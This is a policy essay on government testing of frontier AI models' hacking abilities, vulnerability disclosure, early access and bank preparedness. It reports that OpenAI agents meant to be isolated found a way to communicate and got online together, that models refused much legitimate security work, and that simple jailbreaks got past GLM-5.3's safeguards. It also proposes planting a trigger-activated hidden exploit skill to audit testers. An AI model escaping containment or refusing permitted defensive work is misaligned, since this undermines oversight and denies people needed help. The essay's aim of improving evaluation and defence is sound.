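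The White House is taking more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that three senior officials are to move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because the president's advisers would see unwelcome findings sooner and could also suppress them more easily.

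Publishing findings would make them harder to suppress, but the centre has stopped publishing its research. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported in June that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could protect the centre from being abolished by a later president and could require it to publish. The bill would authorise funding, but Congress would have to provide the money separately.

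The NSA surely has more people who can judge an exploit, but its budget is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them test AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for 2027 to run the new clearinghouse for software flaws. The missing request concerns the clearinghouse, not model testing, and it does not necessarily reflect neglect, because the administration prepared its budget before Trump signed the order.

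A good test can also be wasted if nobody passes on the result. CISA, which would warn many operators, has lost nearly a third of its workforce since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Its acting director planned to hire 300 people to replace some of the roughly 1,000 who had left. The Institute for Progress says CISA still lacked access to Mythos Preview weeks after the model was announced. A water utility would benefit more from money spent on staff to warn it than from the same money spent on more testing.

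### Who should do the testing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Strictly speaking, the order lets the director choose only the threshold, but the objection largely stands. The danger is that the NSA could make an honest mistake and have no outside check to catch it. For instance, if a faulty benchmark task were impossible to solve, every model would score too low, and a dangerous one could fall just below the threshold.

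The federation wants federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluations. The government owns these centres, and contractors such as universities run them under long-term agreements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Restrictions on outside work also keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

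This would be an improvement, but the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The federation proposes that the Defense Department choose them, and the NSA is part of that department. A laboratory that relies on the department for its budget has some reason not to embarrass one of its agencies. Congress could reduce the problem by having the Commerce or Energy Department choose the assessors and letting them report disagreements directly to congressional committees.

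Private auditors have the opposite problem, because they depend on the developers. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that his group had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that OpenAI controls which outsiders can test its unreleased models, and that nondisclosure agreements limit what those testers can say. They are allowed to publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks. An auditor that antagonises a developer may therefore lose its fee and its access to the next model.

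A law could remove much of this dependence without a large government laboratory. It could give accredited auditors a right of access and make nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against reports to a regulator. Developers could pay into a common fund, which Commerce would use to pay the auditors it assigned. An early version of New York's RAISE Act took a weaker approach. It would have required developers to hire their own auditors and publish redacted audits, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*.

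In an October letter that Johnson describes, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to open federal testing to national laboratories, universities, independent researchers and qualified companies. More testers would be more likely to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, but each one with access to an unreleased model is another place somebody could steal it from.

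### Model weights and lists of flaws as targets

The Congressional Research Service warns that keeping sensitive model details and threat data together in federal systems could attract attackers. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, just as it cannot recall weights it has released openly, and a thief could immediately use a list of unpatched flaws.

The NSA has probably lost such secrets before. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts believe came from the agency, and the WannaCry attack used one of them a month later. If one of the government's most secretive agencies could lose its tools, Congress should not assume a new registry or test-bed will be safe.

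Officials can limit the damage from a breach by testing a model on the developer's own servers and never receiving a copy of its weights. But the developer might then see the test questions, which the NSA could not accept for a classified benchmark. The developer could instead bring the model into a government facility on its own locked machines and take them away afterwards. Warner's bill, which would give the NSA access to the weights, neither requires nor rules out such an arrangement.

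Officials also rarely need the details of every flaw. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* describes hash commitments, which let a developer prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing it now. The developer uses a mathematical function to turn its report on the flaw into a short fingerprint, and gives officials only the fingerprint. Once a patch is out, the developer releases the report, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Officials can't tell from a fingerprint how serious a flaw is, so the developer would still have to warn them about the few flaws that need a national response.

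The model under test may also be dangerous. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and got online together. A government laboratory that switched off a model's safeguards could have a similar accident. The laboratory would need to be physically separated from the internet and have people watching the test. Painter told Congress that AI companies now rely largely on other AI systems for such monitoring.

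### When the NSA wants to keep a flaw secret

Suppose a model finds the missing check in the upload program during an NSA test. If the NSA tells the software company, the banks can install a patch. But if a foreign ministry uses the same program, the agency may prefer to say nothing and use the flaw to read the ministry's documents. *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) describes finding and exploiting flaws as a core skill of the NSA and argues that the agency needs the best models for both attack and defence. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview by late April, according to The CyberWire.

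The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017, to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that discovers a flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends whether to disclose it. Other agencies have five working days to object. If the agencies cannot agree, the matter goes to an Equities Review Board, whose members include the Treasury, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Defense Department. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. It can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, officials try to tell the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the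 board reviews that decision every year.

Frontier models strengthen the case for disclosing flaws, except those that are useless without some rare resource. One traditional argument for keeping a flaw secret is that only the United States could exploit it. That argument is much weaker when a commercial model found the flaw overnight, because a rival with a similar model could find it too.

The process may also be too slow for the number of flaws that AI finds. If the board reviewed 20 flaws a week, it would need more than a year and a half to get through the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found and outside firms had confirmed by late May. The process also has a loophole, because agreements with private companies can restrict the government's freedom to disclose a flaw. A badly written confidentiality agreement with an AI developer could keep a bank's software supplier from learning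 about a flaw in its own software.

The best protection would be a rule that any flaw an AI model finds during a government test must be reported straight to the software's maker unless the board votes to delay disclosure. The NSA would then need other agencies' consent to keep a flaw secret. It would be safer still if the AI developer had already told the maker, as Anthropic does with its most severe findings. In an abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, calls for governments, software vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure. Coordination would also help because a maker may not be able to fix hundreds of flaws at once.

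### Who gets the warning

At the Treasury meeting in April, the heads of a few large banks were given information that thousands of smaller banks did not get. Staff at the large banks could start searching for weaknesses at once, while the small bank with the upload program had to wait for news reports.

A private warning can also create legal risks for those who receive it. Ovais Rehman Shah points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation that shareholders might sue a bank's directors for ignoring a serious warning, or argue that the bank should have told investors about the risk. The Federal Trade Commission could treat the warning as evidence that a company's later precautions were unreasonable. Without a written record, neither side could easily prove what the officials had said.

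Shah wants the Treasury, the bank regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance with four safeguards:

- It would describe in advance the conditions for calling a meeting, such as credible evidence that a model is far better than its predecessors at finding or exploiting flaws.
- It would specify who must attend, including the chief executives of systemically important banks and of major energy and healthcare organisations.
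- Officials would have to send those attending a written summary by a deadline.
- Each organisation would have to give the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response.

The summary could stay confidential under the bank examination privilege, a legal protection for communications between banks and their supervisors. Officials may still prefer to leave no record, because lawyers can demand documents and other banks can cite them as precedents. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own accounts of the April meeting, which the agencies cannot review or correct. That is persuasive, but the safeguards protect the banks that attended better than those that did not. To help the others, supervisors could send every bank a version of the summary on the same day, with advice on what to do but no details of unpatched flaws.

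Trusted-partner access creates a similar advantage. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a company could see why officials chose its competitor. For example, an organisation that maintains software used by hundreds of banks would have a better case for early access than one that has a large office in Washington.

### Trade secrets and the Constitution

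Federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. These protections address much of the concern that officials would pass one developer's methods to another, but they do not stop hackers from stealing them.

Secrecy can also protect the government from criticism. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Agencies could reduce this conflict by keeping a full record and publishing a redacted one. New York's law, as first signed, let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, according to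 JD Supra.

A developer could challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require sellers to state plain facts about their products, but stricter about rules that require opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A count of the exploits a model wrote looks like a fact, whereas a judgement that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks looks more like an opinion. A confidential report to an agency is also easier to defend than a forced public statement.

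The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The case concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given regulators. Monsanto had a claim to compensation for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress had made clear how regulators could use it. A testing law should therefore state from the start who may see a developer's information and for what purpose.

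The Fourth Amendment may also require that developers get a chance to object to an inspection before a neutral judge. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule because hotel owners who refused to show police their guest registers faced punishment without that chance. Congress could give developers a quick hearing and still let the government inspect their models. A carefully drafted law could probably survive these objections, though no court has yet decided how they apply to frontier models.

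Existing state laws are a partial test of whether government can evaluate models well and keep the results safe. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advises companies to treat California's and New York's requirements as fully in force unless a court or agency changes that.

### Sharing what the states learn

When New York's law takes effect in January, its new office will start receiving reports that other states might need. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York could do this without new legislation, and could also warn the banks it supervises about a dangerous model even if the federal government did not.

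Every additional state that can read the reports increases the risk of a leak, and some states' public-records laws may have weaker exemptions. New York could limit the damage by sharing a short warning with everyone and the full report only with states that can protect it. The platform was also not designed to hold this kind of secret. While a stolen bank examination mainly harms one bank, a stolen description of how a model escaped its safeguards could help attackers everywhere.

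### How to tell whether the tests are good enough

The most direct way to check the tests would be to compare testers' conclusions with what people later got the models to do. Before each release, the agency would record which attacks it believed the model could not carry out. Six months later, independent researchers with better tools and larger budgets would try to get the model to carry them out. Occasional successes would be normal, but frequent ones would mean the agency's tests had been too weak.

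Developers could also give the agency a model with a hidden skill, without telling the testers. For example, the model might be trained to write excellent exploits only when a request contains a certain phrase. If the testers could not uncover the skill within 30 days, they would probably miss a similar one in a real model. Two teams could test the same model independently to show how much the results depend on who runs the test.

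None of this would reveal classified questions, but somebody outside the testing agency would have to see the results. Congress's audit office could review the NSA's results, and CAISI could start publishing its own again.

The security of the results needs its own test. Hired hackers could try to steal dummy model weights and a list of invented flaws from the systems that would hold the real ones. The government could also publish each year how many flaws its tests of AI models found, how many it reported to the makers within a week, and how many it withheld.

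## What a head start before release is worth

The first organisations in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for almost five months before anyone could download a model that Anthropic considers comparable. Companies that searched their own code fixed many flaws in that time, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic found in it. The value of a head start depends mainly on how fast people write and install patches, and on how soon attackers get an equally good model from somewhere else.

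### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Anthropic began its early-access programme in April with more than 40 technology and infrastructure companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, American Banker reported. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI called the programme a "rare example of a capability reaching defenders meaningfully ahead of attackers". About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries later joined, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

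By 22 May the partners, then about 50, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed, but some partners have published their own results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla could make good use of a head start because it controls the code, employs people who can repair it, and sends updates straight to users' browsers.

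Open-source projects have moved much more slowly. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 of them, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. At that rate, a small team fixing 20 such flaws one at a time would need 40 weeks.

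Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. The total had grown to 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Even 421 is under 2% of the total, so the share of unpatched flaws had barely fallen from "more than 99%" in April.

The percentage understates how quickly maintainers worked, because about nine-tenths of the findings had not yet reached them. People have to check the findings first. Maintainers had fixed roughly one in twelve of the flaws Anthropic had reported by the ledger's count, or one in six by the dashboard's. Many of the flaws were also less urgent than they first seemed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, among flaws for which the ledger gives both ratings.

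Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can see that Anthropic's two totals differ. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also finds "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic will not release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that doesn't explain why its totals differ.

Companies fixing their own code have been faster. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the publicly available Opus 4.7. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers. It says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting patched software into use.

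### How many days of exposure a head start removes

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a few weeks can achieve:

Days exposed = (days to find a flaw + days to make a patch + days to install it) − (head start + days attackers need after release)

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. Suppose the maker of the upload program takes 10 days to find the missing check and 45 to make a patch, and a bank takes 30 to install it, for a total of 85 days. If attackers need 5 days after the model's release to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for 80 days with no head start. A 21-day head start, the period in Senator Warner's bill, cuts this to 59 days, and a 30-day one cuts it to 50.

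The government's own 30-day review does not count as a head start here, because it comes before trusted partners get the model.

A short head start does much less for operators that patch slowly. If a factory has to wait 365 days for a maintenance stop before it can install the patch, 30 days of early access reduce its exposure from 415 days to 385, or by about 7%.

The formula also assumes that attackers can do nothing until they have the new model. But a published patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers may be able to exploit that flaw with a weaker model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The researchers let the model study fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 built working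 attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

The low price excludes a lot of preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, and about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the team reported it.

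Still, the result changes the bank's calculation. The maker of the upload program publishes its patch on day 55. If attackers can turn the patch into an exploit in two days, the bank is exposed from day 57 until it installs the patch on day 85, no matter how long the head start was. The table compares this case with the simple formula.

| Head start | Bank, simple formula | Bank, if the patch gives the flaw away | Factory, simple formula | Factory, if the patch gives the flaw away |
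|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 80 days | 415 days | 415 days |
| 21 days | 59 | 59 | 394 | 394 |
| 30 days | 50 | 50 | 385 | 385 |
| 80 days | 0 | 28 | 335 | 363 |
| 195 days | 0 | 28 | 220 | 363 |

On these numbers, extending a head start beyond 52 days gives the bank or the factory no further protection once the patch has revealed the flaw to attackers. Early access can remove the period when attackers have an exploit and no patch exists, but only faster installation can remove the exposure that remains after the patch is released.

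The period before a patch exists is dangerous enough to be worth removing. In March the security firm Mandiant said patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Even a bank that installs every patch on the day it appears can therefore be attacked before it has a patch to install.

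### Who should get the model first

Community bankers worried about how to protect themselves while large banks got an early look at Mythos Preview, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Early access was useful for more than finding flaws. Anthropic said the model helped one Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email.

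The executive order partly addresses the complaint. As published in the Federal Register, it directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association for community banks, welcomed this. But the order doesn't give small banks a right to a model or set a date by which they should have one.

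Early access to a model may also help a small bank less than it expects, because the bank mostly runs software written by other companies. It can find a flaw but has to wait for the software's maker to patch it. If 400 banks use the same upload program, giving the model to the program's maker could protect all of them, while giving it to one large bank would protect the others only if that bank reported the flaw. Makers of widely used software should therefore get access before banks of any size.

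Large banks would keep an advantage even then, because they install patches faster. With a head start of 30 days, the simple formula gives 22 days of exposure for a bank that needs two days to install the patch and 50 days for a bank that needs 30. Help with installing patches would narrow this gap more than an account with Anthropic would.

### What the clearinghouse adds

The clearinghouse that the executive order put under the Treasury is called Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced it in July and said it had already begun to receive reports of software flaws and decide which were most urgent. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools analyse and rank the reports and remove duplicates, then the institute's analysts pass them to the software's maker.

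Suppose staff at three banks find the missing check in the upload program in the same week. The program's maker would normally get three reports and have to verify each one. Through the clearinghouse, it should get one verified report, and other banks should learn that the patch is urgent. This could shorten the 45 days it takes to make a patch and perhaps the 30 days it takes to install it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that such a service would have "real value if it is executed well". But she thinks the institute has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months, and a six-week wait would use up all of a 30-day head start. She also doubts that the Treasury has the necessary relationships with security researchers and software makers.

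Alex Stamos, the security expert who mocked Anthropic's announcement in April, sees no need for the clearinghouse. He says the private sector is doing the job well, and he would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress assigned this role. His company sells AI security for software code, so he has some interest in defending the private sector's work, though not obviously in rebuilding CISA. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have all started their own coordination projects. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thinks few people will report to the government first, but he values the government's ability to tell operators about a flaw and what to do about it.

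Banks may hesitate to report the flaws they find. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, describes a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, pointed out in early September that this law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. The firm advised companies unsure of their protection to consult a lawyer before sharing. That is sensible advice for one bank, but it delays the warning to the other 399.

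### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards can extend defenders' head start well past a model's release. If the public version refuses to write exploits, attackers gain little of that ability until they get around the safeguards, steal the weights, or download an equally capable open-weight model.

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On the practice network The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6,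 which was four months older. Lyptus Research estimated an average lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The latest estimate is longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking and put it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The groups used different tests, so the longer estimate does not necessarily mean that open-weight developers are falling behind. But closed models improved unusually fast in April, and AISI had warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

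Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites figures showing that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Epoch AI's estimate suggests a wider gap. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with frontier models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But Epoch AI's index combines many tests, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up in writing exploits sooner than in other skills. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warning people about a cheaper rival.

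Attackers can use these models with few restrictions. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long attack on a practice network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable Claude models.

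If a new model's safeguards hold for six and a half months, until an open-weight model catches up, defenders have about 195 days even without early access. The bank's exposure then falls to zero by the simple formula, or to 28 days if the patch reveals the flaw. Good safeguards can therefore be worth more than three or four weeks of early access. But defenders can use those months only if the safeguards let them do their work, and Hugging Face's staff found in July that Anthropic's models refused to help with much of their work. Trusted partners need special access after a model's release as well as before it.

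### How other developers catch up

A rival developer can catch up partly through distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The new model doesn't have to inherit the stronger one's safeguards, because the rival can leave refusals out of the training data. The original developer can block customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, but the rival can spread its requests over thousands of accounts.

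Outsiders cannot easily copy a model that only trusted partners can use, so restricted release may also delay competitors and lengthen the head start. Filters on a public model help in a similar way, because someone copying the model cannot train on exploits it never produced.

However, developers can also teach a model to hack without copying another model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This training needs practice systems and a way to check automatically whether an attack has worked. It doesn't need distillation, so even ending distillation completely would probably not stop capable open-weight models from appearing.

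On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. In the bank example, two weeks would reduce the exposure from 80 days to 66.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous version had scored 33%, so the new model kept most of its gain. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material. No American law required either company to do this or could have made them do more.

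### What an American rule can change

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers. Congress cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights.

So far, however, attackers have had to wait four to seven months for an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones. That is longer than the 85 days in the example, so a bank with a reasonably quick supplier could install the patch before then. An American developer could end that advantage immediately by releasing an equally capable model with open weights or weak safeguards, and a federal rule could prevent this. The case for such a rule is therefore much stronger than the case for holding back every release for 21 days.

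By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But defenders may have patched the most dangerous flaws by then, or attackers may have used the model without anyone noticing. The attacker whom Dream caught exploiting the PHP flaws later in October had software set up for two other Chinese models, so attackers are evidently trying such models, though nobody knows how much they help.

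### Measurements of patching and catch-up

For a large sample of serious flaws, researchers would need to know when somebody found each one, when the vendor heard about it, when a patch came out, and when 90% of users had installed it. They should report the results separately for banks, hospitals and utilities. Gold Eagle could collect most of these dates and publish them without naming the operators. Moussouris wants the government to set a baseline now, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Anthropic's ledger is a poor substitute. Garrity found that the company had updated it only twice, in bulk, so its reveal dates are misleading.

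AISI or CAISI could measure how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones by running the same exploit tests on every major open-weight model within days of its release. They should first remove the model's safeguards and give it the same budget as the closed models. They could then publish how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same score. Investigators would also have to record when criminals first used each model successfully, which may be weeks or months after its release.

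The most direct test would compare software whose makers had early access with similar software whose makers did not. When more software companies apply than a developer can admit, the developer could choose among suitable applicants by lottery. Researchers would count how many flaws attackers exploited in each group during the year after an equally capable open-weight model appeared. If attackers exploited far fewer flaws in the early-access group, a legal guarantee of early access would be easy to defend. If the numbers were about equal because customers had not installed the patches, money would be better spent helping customers install them.

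## How banks can prepare

A bank can do most of its preparation before a stronger model comes out, even without early access to one. In May, euro-area banks had no access to Mythos Preview, while large US banks with access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses. Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told banks that lacking access was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Listing the bank's software comes first, because staff cannot scan or patch a program they don't know the bank runs.

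### Listing systems and the software inside them

A bank first needs a list of its systems. For each one, it should record who looks after it, whether outsiders can reach it, what depends on it and what software it contains. The software is the hardest to list because most programs include parts that other people wrote. An upload program, for example, might use an open-source library to read PDF files, and that library might use another to unpack images. Engineers call a full list of these parts a software bill of materials.

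When the emergency patches came out in October, a bank with such a list could have found its PHP servers within minutes, instead of searching for them while attackers were already trying to break in. A list can also reveal systems that nobody tests properly, which may have been the problem with the employee and loan-broker systems that a hacker used to get into South Korean firms. If the bank no longer needs a system, switching it off removes all its flaws at once.

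A yearly inventory of a bank's technology would soon be out of date. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), by the European Union's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), recommends "continuously updated" inventories that include data stores, AI components and connections between programs.

### Scanning code with current models

The next step is for the bank to search its own code with the best model it can get. Today's models can find many of the flaws that an intruder would find with next year's model. A defender mainly needs to find flaws, and Anthropic's cheaper models come close to its best ones at that, so lacking special access to the best models hurts a bank less than it would hurt an attacker.

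Banks may also come to have legal reasons to use such a tool. Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon for *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that banks will have to decide whether they need Mythos or something similar just to show a court that they took sufficient care.

A bank can scan only code it has, which usually means its own programs and open-source software. Its suppliers have to scan the rest. The bank must also limit who sees the code, since an intruder with a copy could run the same scan. It can ask the AI developer not to keep the code, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and US regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese technology. A bank that chooses one of these models should be ready to explain why.

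Banks can sensibly start with a few important systems, because finding flaws doesn't protect a bank unless it fixes them. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions "have nothing built to absorb this volume" of findings.

### Ranking a thousand findings

In a made-up example, a bank scans its code and gets 1,000 findings. Its staff can fix 40 a week, so clearing them all takes 25 weeks. Only 50 are dangerous, meaning an intruder could reach them from outside and exploit them. If staff fix the findings in random order, a dangerous flaw stays open for about 12.5 weeks on average, but if they fix the dangerous ones first, they finish all 50 in 1.25 weeks.

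If the ranking is slightly wrong, it might put 45 of the dangerous flaws in the top 50 and leave five among the other 950. Those five would wait about 13 weeks on average, and staff probably wouldn't fix the last of them until week 21. An intruder needs only one of the five, but the bank's managers may believe for most of that time that the danger is over.

A ranking is also of little use if nearly every finding is rated urgent. If the bank relied on severity labels as high as Claude's were for open-source code, it would treat about 915 of its 1,000 findings as urgent.

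The table compares these cases. One flaw-week means that one dangerous flaw stays open for one week.

| Ranking | When staff fix the last dangerous flaw | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None, random order | About week 25 | About 625 flaw-weeks |
| Correct | Week 2 | About 32 |
| Misses 5 of the 50 | About week 21 | About 94 |
| Marks 915 findings as urgent | About week 22 | About 570 |

Even the ranking with five mistakes removes 85% of the exposure, so an imperfect ranking is much better than none. But the five missed flaws account for about 70% of the exposure that remains.

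To rank flaws well, the bank needs better evidence than a severity label. It can ask the model to demonstrate each attack on a copy of the system, then have a person check the demonstrations that work. It should also consider what each attack could let an intruder reach next. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chiefs, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, recommends protecting internet-facing systems first and then cloud and internal ones, but adds that threats can also start inside a bank's network. A flaw that nobody can reach from the internet may still be dangerous if an intruder can reach it from the laptop of an employee who fell for a fake login page.

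Staff could test the ranking by checking a random sample of the low-ranked findings. A single sample of 50 from the remaining 950 would miss all five dangerous flaws about three times out of four, so they would do better to sample every week and concentrate on the systems that matter most.

New findings also arrive while staff work through the backlog. If a bank fixes 40 findings a week but receives 30 new ones, its backlog shrinks by only ten a week, and clearing 1,000 takes 100 weeks. The bank therefore has to rank new findings the same way as the old ones, and a dangerous one should go straight to the front.

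### Installing patches sooner

Once a published patch has revealed a flaw, the bank can protect itself only by installing the patch faster. Suppose the small bank takes 30 days, spending one noticing the patch, three testing it and 26 waiting for its monthly maintenance window. Faster testing could save three days at most. If the bank bought a second upload server, it could patch one while the other kept working, and so avoid most of the 26-day wait.

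Large banks often lose time on approvals. Sagraves says there is "no clear owner for how quickly something gets fixed". A bank can decide in advance which patches count as emergencies, who may approve one at night and how staff will undo it if something breaks. Staff can then install the patch on a few machines, watch them for an hour and patch the rest. The ESAs suggest automating this process for high-risk systems and eventually extending it to backup systems, which banks may otherwise leave unpatched.

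Speed has its own risks, as the NSA's outage in November showed. Banks can reduce them by making fewer other changes at the same time. HSBC has paused non-mandatory system changes to concentrate on security, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Pausing other changes frees specialists and makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

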